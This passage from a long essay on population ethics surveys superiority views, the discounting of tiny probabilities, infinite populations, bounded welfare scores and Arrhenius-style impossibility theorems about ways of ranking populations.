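4. For any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives would be worse.
5. So the ten billion excellent lives would outweigh any number of hellish lives.

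Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. Nebel's formula avoids it by giving hellish lives a negative first number, which means accepting a break in the ladder of pain. The simplest version still ranks a world with one excellent life and a trillion barely bad ones (100, −1 trillion) above an empty world (0, 0). With Nebel's thresholds, these two worlds are incomparable, but eleven excellent lives would make up for any number of barely bad ones. A defender could instead reject the second premise, but Baker finds this ad hoc because every barely good life is supposed to make the world better.

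### Gambling on a great life

Superiority views face a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, describes a couple who are about to conceive a child, Sally, by fertility treatment. They have three options:

| Option | With a tiny probability p | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sally has a wonderful life | Sally never exists |
| A+ | Sally has an even better life | Sally has a drab life with some pain |
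| Z | Sally has a drab life without pain | Sally has a drab life without pain |

The probable addition principle implies that A+ is better for Sally than A, because she is better off in the cases where she would have existed anyway and has a life worth living in the others. Minimal prudence implies that Z is better for her than A+ if p is small enough, since a one-in-a-googolplex chance of a wonderful life isn't worth nearly certain pain. Z is therefore better for her than A. Nebel calls this the intrapersonal repugnant conclusion: a sure mediocre life is better for a person than a small enough chance of a wonderful life and otherwise never existing. Combined with four more principles, it implies the original repugnant conclusion, though it isn't repugnant in itself.

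Suppose p is one in ten million, and there are ten million separate groups of ten billion possible people each. One group, chosen at random, will live wonderful lives, and nobody else will ever exist.

1. Populations of the same size are equally good if everyone in them has the same welfare. So it doesn't matter which group the draw picks.
2. If two prospects treat everyone equally and all their possible outcomes are equally good, the prospects are equally good. So the draw is as good as a guarantee that the first group will exist.
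3. If two prospects treat everyone equally and one is better for each person who might exist, it is better overall. Each person has only a one-in-ten-million chance in the draw, so guaranteeing everyone a mediocre life is better. Nebel calls this principle weak Pareto for equal risk.
4. A guaranteed outcome is better than another guaranteed outcome exactly when the outcome itself is better. So 100 million billion mediocre lives are better than ten billion wonderful ones.

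Defenders of a superiority view can stop the argument early by denying minimal prudence. Suppose we rank gambles by their expected amounts of important and trivial goods, with important goods taking priority. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a life at (100, 0) and otherwise a life at (0, −1,000) has an expected value of about (0.0001, −1,000). It ranks above a certain life at (0, 1,000), so we should accept almost certain misery for a tiny chance of excellence. Nebel calls such a decision theory "absurdly reckless". His own thresholds make the gamble permissible rather than required, but he admits that they still violate minimal prudence.

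The probable addition principle is easier to doubt, because many philosophers deny that existing can be better for someone than never existing. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that Nebel's argument doesn't need it. He instead assumes that a chance of a good life is better for a person than a chance of a bad one, when the alternative in each case is never existing. He also slightly strengthens two of the other premises. He concludes that the only plausible way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to reject weak Pareto for equal risk.

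### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, offers a reason to reject it. She points out that on many views that avoid the repugnant conclusion, we should treat very small probabilities as zero. Suppose we ignore probabilities below one in a million. Each person's chance of a wonderful life in the draw then counts for nothing, so a sure mediocre life is better for every one of them. But the draw is certain to give ten billion people wonderful lives, and on a superiority view that is better than any number of mediocre ones. The draw is therefore better overall, although worse for each person.

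Ignoring tiny probabilities also removes the recklessness, since a one-in-a-googolplex chance of excellence no longer counts. It is useful outside population ethics too. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) discusses a stranger who promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return for a little money. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can refuse, even though maximising expected value may require paying.

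Deciding which probabilities to ignore is harder. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery with so many equally likely prizes that each has a negligible probability. Someone who ignored them all would see no value in the lottery, though it is clearly worth entering. Nebel's draw has the same structure, because each group has only a one-in-ten-million chance of existing. To treat the wonderful lives as certain, someone who ignores small probabilities has to group the outcomes by how well people live, regardless of who those people are.

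A fixed threshold also leads to inconsistent choices over time. Suppose a woman has a ticket that gives her a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Before the toss, her overall chance is one in two million, which she ignores, so she pays a small fee to exchange the ticket for a modest benefit on heads. If the coin lands heads, the ticket's one-in-a-million chance is large enough to count, so she pays again to get the ticket back. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, she would have done better to keep her ticket. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, concludes that this kind of exploitation makes discounting small probabilities less plausible.

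### The Preposterous Conclusion

Combining superiority with discounting allows a worse exploit. Barrington (2022), in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, assumes that great lives start at welfare 80 and that we ignore outcomes less likely than one in a million. On the combined view, a one-in-a-million chance of a great life is better than a certain mediocre life. Barrington starts with that choice and alters it step by step, without changing which option is better on this view.

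| Step | Change | Why the view still prefers the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The gamble gives a one-in-a-million chance of a life at 80, otherwise nothing; the safe option gives a certain mediocre life | Only the gamble offers a great life |
| 1 | In a new outcome, just under one in a million, the safe option gives a great life and the gamble gives nothing | The new outcome is too improbable to count |
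| 2 | The safe option's mediocre life rises to just under 80 | The life still isn't great |
| 3 | In the ignored outcome, the safe option gives a life at 100 and the gamble a life at −100 | The outcome still doesn't count |
| 4 | In the most likely outcome, the gamble gives a life at −100 instead of nothing | The view maximises the chance of a great life and considers other lives only to break ties |
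| 5 | A million outcomes like the one in step 3 replace it and take up most of the probability | Each one is too improbable to count |
| 6 | Any number of people receive these lives instead of one, except that the gamble's great outcome contains ten billion people at 80 | Ten billion great lives beat any number of lesser ones |

If the ignored outcomes each fall short of the threshold by one in a billion, the gamble now gives everyone a 99.9999% chance of a life at −100. The safe option gives everyone a 99.9% chance of a life at 100, and otherwise a life just under 80. On this view, the gamble is still better. This is the Preposterous Conclusion that near-certain hell for any number of people is better than near-certain heaven.

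A discounter could look at the total probability of a great life instead of the probability of each outcome. Barrington grants that this would block step 5, because the safe option's chance of a great life would then be 99.9%. But it doesn't affect the first four steps. After step 4, the gamble's total chance of a great life is one in a million and the safe option's is slightly less, so the view still implies that almost certain torment is better than an almost certain life just under 80.

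Another reply gives avoiding horrible lives, those at −80 or below, the same priority as great lives. The argument still works if it uses lives just above −80. If the priority covers every life below zero, the view implies that we should reject a nearly certain life at just under 80 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of a life just bad enough not to be worth living.

### Replacing small losses with small risks

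Defenders who deny the ladder of welfare levels can escape Arrhenius's impossibility theorems for certain outcomes, which rely on it. Thornley rebuilds the ladder out of probabilities. Even if no series of slight losses leads from an autonomous life to one of mere pleasure, someone's risk of that loss can rise from zero to one in tiny steps. Thornley proves that no ranking of risky prospects satisfies all of these conditions, assuming that comparisons between prospects can be chained:

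- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.
- Risky general non-extreme priority: raising enough people from barely good to very good lives can make up for a tiny increase in one person's risk of dropping to the next level down.
- Risky non-elitism: a tiny increase in a better-off person's risk of dropping one level can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that lower level.
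- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding any number of good lives.
- Weak quality addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough very good lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones.

The increase in risk can be as small as 10^−100. If a coin had that chance of landing heads and you had tossed it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, your chance of ever having seen heads would still be below 10^−73. It seems obvious that benefits to enough other people could make up for such a small increase. But after 10^100 such increases the loss is certain, even though the benefits made up for each one.

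The simplest superiority view breaks the chain at the first step, because it implies that no amount of pleasure for others can justify even a 10^−100 risk to one person's autonomy. Ignoring tiny probabilities only moves the break to the point where the risk becomes large enough to count. A defender could instead refuse to rank risky prospects and apply the view only to outcomes that are certain. Thornley objects that the view would then have no practical use, since even a couple deciding whether to have a child can't know how many grandchildren will follow.

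## Infinite populations and sums that do not converge

Every population considered so far has been finite. But some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets, as Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite*. In such a universe, the total view can imply that almost nothing we do makes the world better or worse. The online article *Infinities in ethics* gives saving the whales as an example, since there will be infinitely many whales whether or not we save the ones on Earth.

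### When the order of a sum matters

A sum of infinitely many numbers converges if its running total approaches a single number. For 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, that number is 2. Other sums diverge. The running total of 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit, while that of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternates between 1 and 0.

Some sums converge to different numbers in different orders:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + … ≈ 0.69

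1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … ≈ 1.04

Both lines contain the same terms, but the second puts two positive terms before each negative one. Mathematicians call such a sum conditionally convergent. Its positive terms alone would add up to infinity and its negative terms alone to minus infinity, so the total depends on how fast we use up each group. Bernhard Riemann showed in the nineteenth century that reordering the terms can give any total. To get 5, we add positive terms until the running total passes 5, add negative terms until it drops below 5, and repeat. Because the terms shrink toward zero, the running total settles on 5.

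If each term in the sum is one person's welfare, the sum has no total until we put the people in order, and people have no natural order. Averages have the same problem. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have welfare −1. If we count them alternately, the running average approaches 0. If we count two people at 1 for each person at −1, it approaches 1/3, though nobody's welfare has changed.

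This matters even to someone who can affect only a few lives. Tarsney and Thomas point out that in an infinite world, the average view coincides with a critical-level rule rather than just approaching one, and the critical level is the average welfare of the background population. In the example, that level is 0 or 1/3 depending on the order, so creating someone at 0.2 improves the world under the first order and worsens it under the second.

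### Summing outward from a point

One obvious repair is to add up welfare in order of time or space. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed that one act produces more welfare than another if, from some moment on, its cumulative total stays higher. Economists call this kind of rule the overtaking criterion. It ranks an endless series of generations at welfare level 2 above an endless series at level 1, although both totals are infinite, and it counts saving a whale as an improvement.

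When we add up welfare across space, the total can depend on where we start. Imagine people spaced evenly along an endless line. One person has welfare 0, everyone to the right has 1, and everyone to the left has −1. If we start from the person with welfare 0 and add one more neighbour on each side at a time, the total stays at 0. If we start five places to the right, it settles at 10, and if we start five places to the left, it settles at −10. Whether this world is better than, worse than or as good as an empty one therefore depends on the starting point. A defender can require the ranking to be the same from every starting point, but then this world and the empty one are incomparable.

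Summing over time can give worse results. In *Infinite Utility*, Cain (1995) imagines an infinite universe of immortal people who never move, with finitely many in any finite region. We must create a sphere one foot across whose diameter grows by a foot a year. In one version, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy, and in the other this is reversed.

At any moment, each sphere contains finitely many people, and infinitely many are outside. Vallentyne's rule therefore favours the sphere of suffering. But each sphere eventually reaches everyone. In the sphere of suffering, each person gets at most a finite period of happiness followed by endless suffering, while in the sphere of happiness, each person suffers for at most a finite time and is then happy forever.

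The problem also arises when people are mortal and the population is finite at any one time. In another of Cain's cases, the population starts with one person and triples every month, and everyone lives for 80 years and one month. Either people have a headache for their first month only, or they have one for the other 80 years. A month counts as −1 with a headache and 1 without, so each life totals 959 in the first case and −959 in the second. Yet the cumulative total across the population is higher in the second case, because people in their first month always outnumber everyone else by at least two to one.

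*Infinite utility* (Jonsson 2021) gives a version in which every period is bad although every life is good. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods. The first person has welfare of −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Their lifetime totals are 2, 8 and 32. But the second period contains the first person's 4 and the second person's −8, for a total of −4, and the third period totals −16.

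A defender can avoid these results by adding up whole lives in order of birth. The score can then change if the same people are born in a different order, as with Grill's birth cohorts. Suppose one person is born in each period. In future X, births alternate between people at 10 and people at 2. Future Y contains the same people, each one unit worse off, but two people at 9 are born before each person at 1. The average is 6 per birth in X and about 6.33 in Y. From the tenth birth onwards, the running total is always higher in Y, so the overtaking criterion ranks Y above X even though everyone is worse off in Y.

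As with Grill's cohorts, relativity adds a further difficulty, because observers can disagree about which events are simultaneous. Cain imagines an act that produces an endless series of good events, each worth 1, and an endless series of bad events, the first worth −1/2 and the rest −1. For one observer, each good event coincides with the bad event of the same number, so the running total is always 1/2. For a second observer, the first bad event comes before everything else and each later one coincides with the previous good event, so the running total is always −1/2. Vallentyne's rule therefore makes the act right for the first observer and wrong for the second.

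Ord assigns infinite sums precise values using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the value ω, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω, and lowering one term by 1 lowers the sum by 1. But delaying the series 1, 2, 3, … by one period, so that it starts with 0, lowers its value by ω. Ord thinks this is unavoidable, because taking one unit from every period of the original series also gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and that has to count as a loss.

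Some values also depend on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter, which mathematicians use to construct the hyperreals. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of positions in a series count as "large". The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is infinitely good if the set of odd positions is large, and infinitely bad if the set of even positions is. Ord treats the sign as indeterminate in such cases. He also acknowledges that his method needs a privileged starting point in space, which our universe probably doesn't have.

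Discounting is a more familiar way to make a sum converge. If each generation counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of generations, each with a welfare of 1, totals 100. But the thousandth generation after ours counts for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as ours, and moving happy lives earlier counts as an improvement even if it makes no one happier.

### Comparing worlds person by person

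Another repair is to add up the differences in each person's welfare between the two worlds, counting a person's welfare as 0 in a world where they don't exist. When only finitely many people are affected, this works just like the total view. It also gives the right answer about the spheres, because everyone is better off with the sphere of happiness.

Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending the total view have a similar advantage. If we can affect only a finite part of the universe, or predict only finite effects, these extensions let us reason as if only that part existed. But Tarsney and Wilkinson also discuss improbable physical scenarios in which our acts have infinite predictable effects, and they consider the problems these scenarios raise unresolved.

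The original difficulty returns when there are infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. Jonsson adapts Parfit's example of a society that can conserve a resource or deplete it. With conservation, everyone who ever lives has welfare 2. With depletion, the first two people have welfare 3 and everyone after them has welfare 1, forever. Conservation seems clearly better, but the rule leaves the choice unranked. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who exists. The people who exist only with conservation contribute infinitely many differences of +2, and those who exist only with depletion contribute infinitely many of −1, so the total again depends on the order in which the differences are added.

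Cain's sphere raises the same problem even if people live for only 80 years. Whichever version we choose, infinitely many people have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones. Cain suggests that utilitarians might first compare outcomes person by person, then use Vallentyne's rule in some of the cases this leaves unsettled. With 80-year lives, this approach would favor confining the suffering to the inside of the sphere.

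But a planner who used the second rule whenever the first gave no ranking could end up with circular preferences. Future X is better than future Y because everyone in it is better off. A third future, W, contains entirely different people, all at 6.2. The first rule cannot rank W against X or Y, so the planner compares running totals. W's total overtakes that of X, which averages 6, but stays behind that of Y, which averages about 6.33. The planner therefore prefers X to Y, Y to W and W to X, and would pay a small fee for each switch.

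Jonsson proposes comparing each person in one future with whoever is born at the same time in the other. In the depletion case, the third person born and everyone born later are at 2 with conservation and at 1 with depletion, so conservation is better. Jonsson defends this with Parfit's view that it makes no moral difference whether two outcomes contain the same future people. He acknowledges that the rule can conflict with what is better for each actual person.

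### Armstrong's upper and lower limits

Stuart Armstrong, who defended the sadistic conclusion, developed a formula with the philosopher Amanda Askell that needs no order at all. As *Infinite ethics comparisons* explains, it uses an upper limit s and a lower limit i. Roughly, s is the highest welfare level that infinitely many people have or come arbitrarily close to, and i is the lowest such level. The score is the average of the two:

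m = (s + i) / 2

Armstrong assumes that individual welfare lies within a finite range. A population with infinitely many people at welfare 1 and infinitely many at welfare −1 scores 0, however we arrange or relabel its members.

The drawback is that most changes in welfare do not affect the score. Ten billion people could fall from 1 to −100 without changing either limit, because ten billion is a finite number. Even infinitely many gains can leave the score unchanged. Armstrong compares a world with infinitely many people at each of the welfare levels 4, 3 and 0 to one with infinitely many at each of 4, 2 and 0. The first seems better, but both have limits of 4 and 0 and therefore score 2.

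Armstrong gives a reason not to trust the intuition that the first world is better. We can turn the second world into the first by raising everyone at 2 to 3, which makes nobody worse off. But we can also produce the same pattern of welfare without making anyone better off, by lowering everyone at 2 to 0 and infinitely many of the people at 4 to 3, while leaving infinitely many at 4.

This reply explains some of the ties but not why the formula gives so much weight to extremes. If everyone is at 6, the score is 6. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many planets with a million people each, and on every planet one person is at 20 and the rest are at 0. The score is then 10, although nearly everyone is at 0 instead of 6.

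### Pareto against anonymity

Armstrong's ties reflect a conflict between two of the conditions in the argument for critical-level utilitarianism: the Pareto principle, under which any gain without a loss is an improvement, and anonymity, under which it doesn't matter who has which welfare level.

If one person in the earlier example rises from −1 to 1, the Pareto principle implies that the world has improved. But infinitely many people remain at each level, so redistributing the existing levels could have produced the same result. The person who rises takes the place of someone at 1, who takes the place of another person at 1, and so on without end, so nobody has to move down. Full anonymity therefore implies that the two worlds are equally good.

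Nobody loses, because the vacated −1 passes along a similar endless chain of people who were already at −1. In a finite population, any such chain has to close into a loop, and whenever someone in a loop gains, someone else in it loses, so the two principles never conflict there.

Fatalini and Serafin (2026), in *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system*, describe when anonymity is compatible with the Pareto principle in infinite populations. An earlier theorem shows that the two are compatible exactly when the permitted reshuffles, alone or combined, move welfare levels only around finite loops. Exchanging the levels of finitely many people therefore creates no conflict with the Pareto principle, but shifting levels along an endless queue does.

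That theorem allows rankings with gaps. A ranking without gaps can also satisfy the Pareto principle and anonymity for finite reshuffles, but its existence depends on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain infinite sets of choices exist without giving a rule for making them. Nobody can write such a ranking down, so a planner couldn't consult it. Fatalini and Serafin prove that it can exist even in a version of mathematics without the ultrafilters that Ord's method needs, so it requires weaker assumptions than his method does.

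Numerical scores face tighter limits. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, combine a new theorem with earlier results to show when a score can satisfy anonymity for finite reshuffles:

| Change that must raise the score, if nobody loses | When an anonymous score exists |
|---|---|
| At least one person gains | Never, if there are two or more welfare levels |
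| Infinitely many people gain | Never, if there are two or more welfare levels |
| The share of people who gain approaches 100% along the series | Only with finitely many welfare levels |
| All but finitely many people gain | Only if no set of levels is ordered like the integers |
| Everyone gains | Only if no set of levels is ordered like the integers |

The new result is in the fourth row. The set of levels 1, 2, 3, … passes the test because it has a lowest member. The set of all levels between 0 and 1 fails because it includes series that rise without a highest member and fall without a lowest.

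When the possible welfare levels are 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi's score first compares how many people are at level 1 in each world, and the world with fewer is better. If the numbers are equal and finite, it compares level 2 in the same way, and so on. The score satisfies even full anonymity. But if both worlds have infinitely many people at level 1, the comparison stops there, so raising infinitely many others from level 2 to level 100 does not affect the result.

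*On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) describes an explicit ranking that satisfies the full Pareto principle for levels like these. It takes the lowest level at which the worlds differ, finds the first person in the queue who is above that level in only one world, and ranks that world higher. This violates anonymity, because if the first two people exchange levels 1 and 2, the world where the first person has 2 ranks higher. Raising that person from 1 to 2 also outweighs lowering everyone else from 100 to 2.

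### Finite populations of unlimited size

Infinite values can arise even if every possible population is finite. Suppose a gamble has a chance of 1/2ⁿ of creating 2ⁿ happy lives, for every whole number n from 1 upwards. If each life has a welfare of 1, the expected total is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which mathematicians have discussed since the eighteenth century. Its expected total is infinite, so a planner who maximises expected welfare prefers it to any population of fixed size. Whatever the result, the planner would also prefer another try. If the gamble produces 2⁴⁰ lives, about 1.1 trillion, the planner would give them all up before they begin and try again, with a 50% chance of producing only two people and about a one in 550 billion chance of doing at least as well.

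Ordinary expected values also fail to distinguish the gamble from a half chance of playing it, since both are infinite. Ord's hyperreal values do distinguish them, but they again depend on the order of summation. Adding the contributions toss by toss gives ω, whereas adding them in order of possible payoff (1, 2, 3, …) gives roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω, which is far smaller.

Such gambles also arise outside thought experiments. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, and we think the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1%. For any particular risk above zero, the expected future is finite, at about 100 years for 1% and a million years for 0.0001%. But the average over these possibilities is infinite, because the smallest risks give such long expected futures.

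A planner who sums welfare is also vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which someone gains control of a decision by making an improbable promise of enormous value. Suppose the planner is responsible for 10 billion people, each at welfare 100, for a total of 10¹². A stranger offers to create 10³⁰ people at welfare 1 somewhere out of sight if the planner lets everyone die. The planner thinks the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in 10¹⁵. The expected gain is 10¹⁵, a thousand times the loss, so the planner should accept.

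The planner could reply that larger promises are less believable. If a promise of N lives always has less than a 1/N chance of being true, the expected gain is always less than one life. But the stranger can add a zero to the promise without effort, and it's hard to see why each zero should make the promise at least ten times less likely to be true. Accepting that infinite stakes outweigh everything else doesn't help much either. As Joe Carlsmith argues in *On infinite ethics*, the hard problem is how to value different infinite outcomes, and gambles over them.

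### Putting a ceiling on the score

Many decision theorists respond by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Let T be total welfare and let the score be

S = T / (|T| + 10¹²)

The score is always between −1 and 1. The planner's 10 billion people score 0.5, while the stranger's offer has an expected score below 10⁻¹⁵, so the planner refuses. Under this score, the St Petersburg gamble is worth only about as much as a guaranteed 39 happy lives.

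S always rises with T, so the ceiling doesn't change the ranking of outcomes that are certain, and Z still ranks above A. Avoiding the repugnant conclusion as well requires limiting what population size or mediocre lives contribute, as several earlier repairs do, and this makes the same exploits possible again.

The ceiling makes the planner timid under risk. A guaranteed total of 10¹³ scores about 0.909, while a 90% chance of any larger total, with nothing otherwise, scores less than 0.9. The planner therefore turns down a 90% chance of ten million times as much welfare. If the 10¹² in the formula were 10³⁰, the planner would take that gamble. However, the planner would also accept the stranger's offer, which would score about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 10⁻¹⁸ for the existing people.

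The choice also now depends on people it doesn't affect. Suppose a distant civilisation already has a total welfare of 10¹⁴. With the original formula, the safe option then scores about 0.991 and the gamble about 0.999, so the planner should gamble. The Egyptology objection therefore applies to the total view once its score has a ceiling. Ord makes the related complaint that, with a bound, we can no longer hold that an extra happy life has the same value however many others there are. He thinks it is premature to change our values in finite cases to avoid a technical problem with infinite ones.

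The lower limit leads to recklessness about suffering. A world with a total of −10¹⁴ scores about −0.990. Suppose the planner can take a gamble with a 2% chance of bringing the total to zero and a 98% chance of multiplying the suffering by any number the stranger names. The gamble's expected score is never below −0.98, so the planner should take it. Treating tiny probabilities as zero wouldn't help, because neither probability is tiny.

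## Proofs that no formula avoids every bad case

Critics have found an exploit for every repair so far, but perhaps nobody has thought of the right formula yet. Impossibility theorems address this possibility by proving that no ranking of populations can satisfy every condition in a certain set, though each condition is hard to deny. The proofs apply even to formulas that nobody has written down. Such a theorem doesn't identify which condition a given formula will violate, and it is a problem only for someone who accepts all the conditions.

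### From excellent lives to barely good ones

Gustaf Arrhenius proved six of the best-known theorems, and Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short versions of all of them. One needs only three conditions, besides transitivity:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make a population worse.
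- Inequality aversion: lowering a better-off group to some level doesn't make things worse if it raises enough worse-off people to that same level.

We start with 10 billion people at welfare 100. Dominance addition allows us to raise them all to 101 and add 990 billion people at 1. Next, we move everyone to 2. The original people lose 99 units each and the newcomers gain one each, so total welfare stays the same. If 990 billion newcomers are too few to justify this levelling, inequality aversion guarantees that some larger number is enough. Finally, raising everyone from 2 to 3 is an improvement by egalitarian dominance. A trillion people at 3 are therefore better than 10 billion at 100. The same steps work for any number of excellent lives, so the repugnant conclusion follows.

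As with the mere addition argument, anyone who rejects that conclusion has to object to the addition, the levelling or the chaining of the steps.

Dominance addition is the easiest condition to question. If adding good lives can make the world worse, as opponents of mere addition believe, this loss might outweigh a small gain to everyone else.

### Arrhenius's stronger theorem

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaces dominance addition with conditions that he considers more compelling. He keeps egalitarian dominance and adds these:

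- General non-extreme priority: raising enough people from barely good to excellent lives can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- Non-elitism: if a better-off person drops slightly, raising enough worse-off people to her new level can make up for it.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- Quality addition: whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones.

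The priority and non-elitism conditions concern slight losses, but applying them repeatedly produces large ones. In the illustration below, each population is at least as good as the one above it.

| Population | Reason |
|---|---|
| 100 people at 100, 110 at 3 | Starting point |
| 200 at 100, 10 at −100 | Priority: 100 people rise from 3 to 100 while ten fall to −100 |
| 200 at 100, 20,000 at 1 | Weak non-sadism: 20,000 good lives replace ten terrible ones |
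| 20,200 at 2 | Non-elitism: 200 people fall to 2 and 20,000 rise to it |
| 20,200 at 3 | Egalitarian dominance: everyone gains |

The last step is a strict improvement, so the bottom row is better than the top one. Both rows include 110 people at 3. The top row adds 100 excellent lives, and the bottom row adds 20,090 barely good ones. Quality addition implies that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the barely good ones, provided there are enough excellent lives. If 100 are too few, we can build the same chain for any larger number, so the conditions contradict each other.

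Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius weakens quality addition. His version requires only that adding enough excellent lives be at least as good as adding a group of people in torment together with any number of barely good lives. The proof then applies even to people who accept the repugnant conclusion but not the very repugnant conclusion. Thomas found a mistake in this part of the proof. To fix it, he requires the number of people in torment, and how badly off they are, to be the same whoever else exists. He thinks the corrected result is nearly as troubling as the original.

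Arrhenius infers that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false, and that a satisfactory moral theory may not exist. His theorem holds even if we can compare everyone's welfare exactly, so better information about welfare wouldn't help. It differs in this respect from the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences, where the standard solution is to allow comparisons of welfare between people.

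Giving up transitivity doesn't clearly help either. Arrhenius has restated his theorems as claims about what we ought to choose, which don't need a transitive ranking. The result is a situation in which every available option is wrong. Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* shows that the mere addition paradox also arises when a rule for choosing from sets of options replaces the ranking. The rule only has to be path independent, which roughly means that splitting a set into parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing among those options gives the same result as choosing from the whole set.

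Knutsson rejects the priority condition. He thinks it would be wrong to let someone suffer so that people who are already doing well can do even better, and calls the theorems "non-issues" for views like his. This reply blocks the step that puts ten people in torment. But the proof with 990 billion newcomers involves no suffering, so anyone who also values happiness still has to deal with it. Superiority views can instead deny that a series of slight steps connects excellent lives to mediocre ones, although Thornley's theorem about risky prospects makes this much less attractive.

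### Why avoiding one conclusion brings in the other

Arrhenius's conditions cover all rankings. Bossert and colleagues prove a result about a narrower class that includes many of the repairs. In their generalised variable-value class, a population of n people who are all at welfare a scores

V = f(n) × (a − γ)

Here f is positive and never falls as n rises, and γ is a fixed reference level. If γ is zero, these are Hurka's principles, including the average view when f is constant. If f(n) = n, γ is an ordinary critical level. The definition does not determine how to rank unequal populations, so the theorem also assumes the limit property. If we keep adding people at level 10 to any group, the whole population must eventually rank no higher than an equally large one with everyone at 10.1, and no lower than one with everyone at 9.9. The same must hold for any other level and any margin, however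 small.

Every formula in the class that has the limit property and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion. The proof considers two cases.

Suppose γ is positive, say 5, so that two people at 5 score zero. Take a very large population at 10 and add one person at −10. By the limit property, the result is nearly as good as if everyone were at 10, so it ranks above the two people at 5. Now add instead a far larger number of people at 4 to the original population. The result is about as good as if everyone were at 4, so it ranks below the two people at 5. Adding the miserable person is therefore better than adding the people with good lives.

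If γ is zero or negative, the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion only if f has an upper limit. When a population has so many people at 10 that f is almost at that limit, adding one person at −10 makes little difference. Adding enough people at 4 instead brings the population close to the level of one in which everyone is at 4, and f can't rise enough to offset the drop, so the formula ranks this addition as worse than adding the one person at −10.

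The theorem covers number-dampened and critical-level utilitarianism, along with formulas that multiply f(n) by the welfare of the median person. These median formulas rank three people at 1, 2 and 3 above three people at 0, 0 and 6, although both groups have the same total. They can also lead to the sadistic conclusion. Suppose there are three people at 10 and f(n) = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). Adding one person at −1 leaves the median at 10 and gives a score of about 34, while adding four people at 1 lowers the median to 1 and the score to about 5.

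Geometrism lacks the limit property because the best-off person keeps their full weight no matter how many others there are. It avoids both conclusions, as do some formulas that count only the worst-off person. Asheim and Zuber's formula also lacks the property but still implies the sadistic conclusion.

Bossert and colleagues also describe a ranking outside their class that has the limit property and avoids both conclusions. It follows the total view, except that it places every one-person population above every larger one, even when the one person is in agony and the larger population is billions of happy people.

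Bossert and colleagues also show that formulas in their class with the limit property violate mere addition whenever they avoid the repugnant conclusion. *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears, 2020) proves that equivalence under some basic assumptions.

### Doing without mere addition

Opponents of mere addition can use similar reasoning to reject weak non-sadism. They hold that adding enough barely good lives to an excellent population can produce a population worse than one with only drab lives. If the excellent population has trillions of members for each person in a small tormented group, the excellent and tormented people together might well be better than the drab population. Adding the tormented group would then be better than adding the barely good lives, which weak non-sadism rules out.

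A newer theorem, the Additive Impossibility Result, blocks this escape. It replaces weak non-sadism with the condition that some number of terrible lives, existing alone, is worse than any population made up entirely of good lives. Because this condition compares whole populations, someone can accept it whatever they think about adding people. The theorem also uses versions of the priority and non-elitism conditions, and assumes that small steps connect any two welfare levels. Its last condition is that, whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is better than adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

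Together these conditions lead in a circle. Here is an illustration, in which each population is worse than the next:

1. 4,030,010 people are at 1.
2. Four million of them rise to 2, while 30,010 fall to −101. Enough small gains can outweigh these losses, by repeated use of priority and non-elitism.
3. 100 people at 100 replace the four million at 2 and ten of the people at −101. This follows from the condition about excellent additions, with the other 30,000 tormented people as the background.
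4. Everyone moves to −100. By non-elitism, a gain of one unit for each of the 30,000 can make up for the 100 people's losses.

The fourth population consists only of people in torment, so it is worse than the first, in which every life is good. The first population would therefore be worse than itself. The proof requires only that "worse than" never forms a cycle, not full transitivity.

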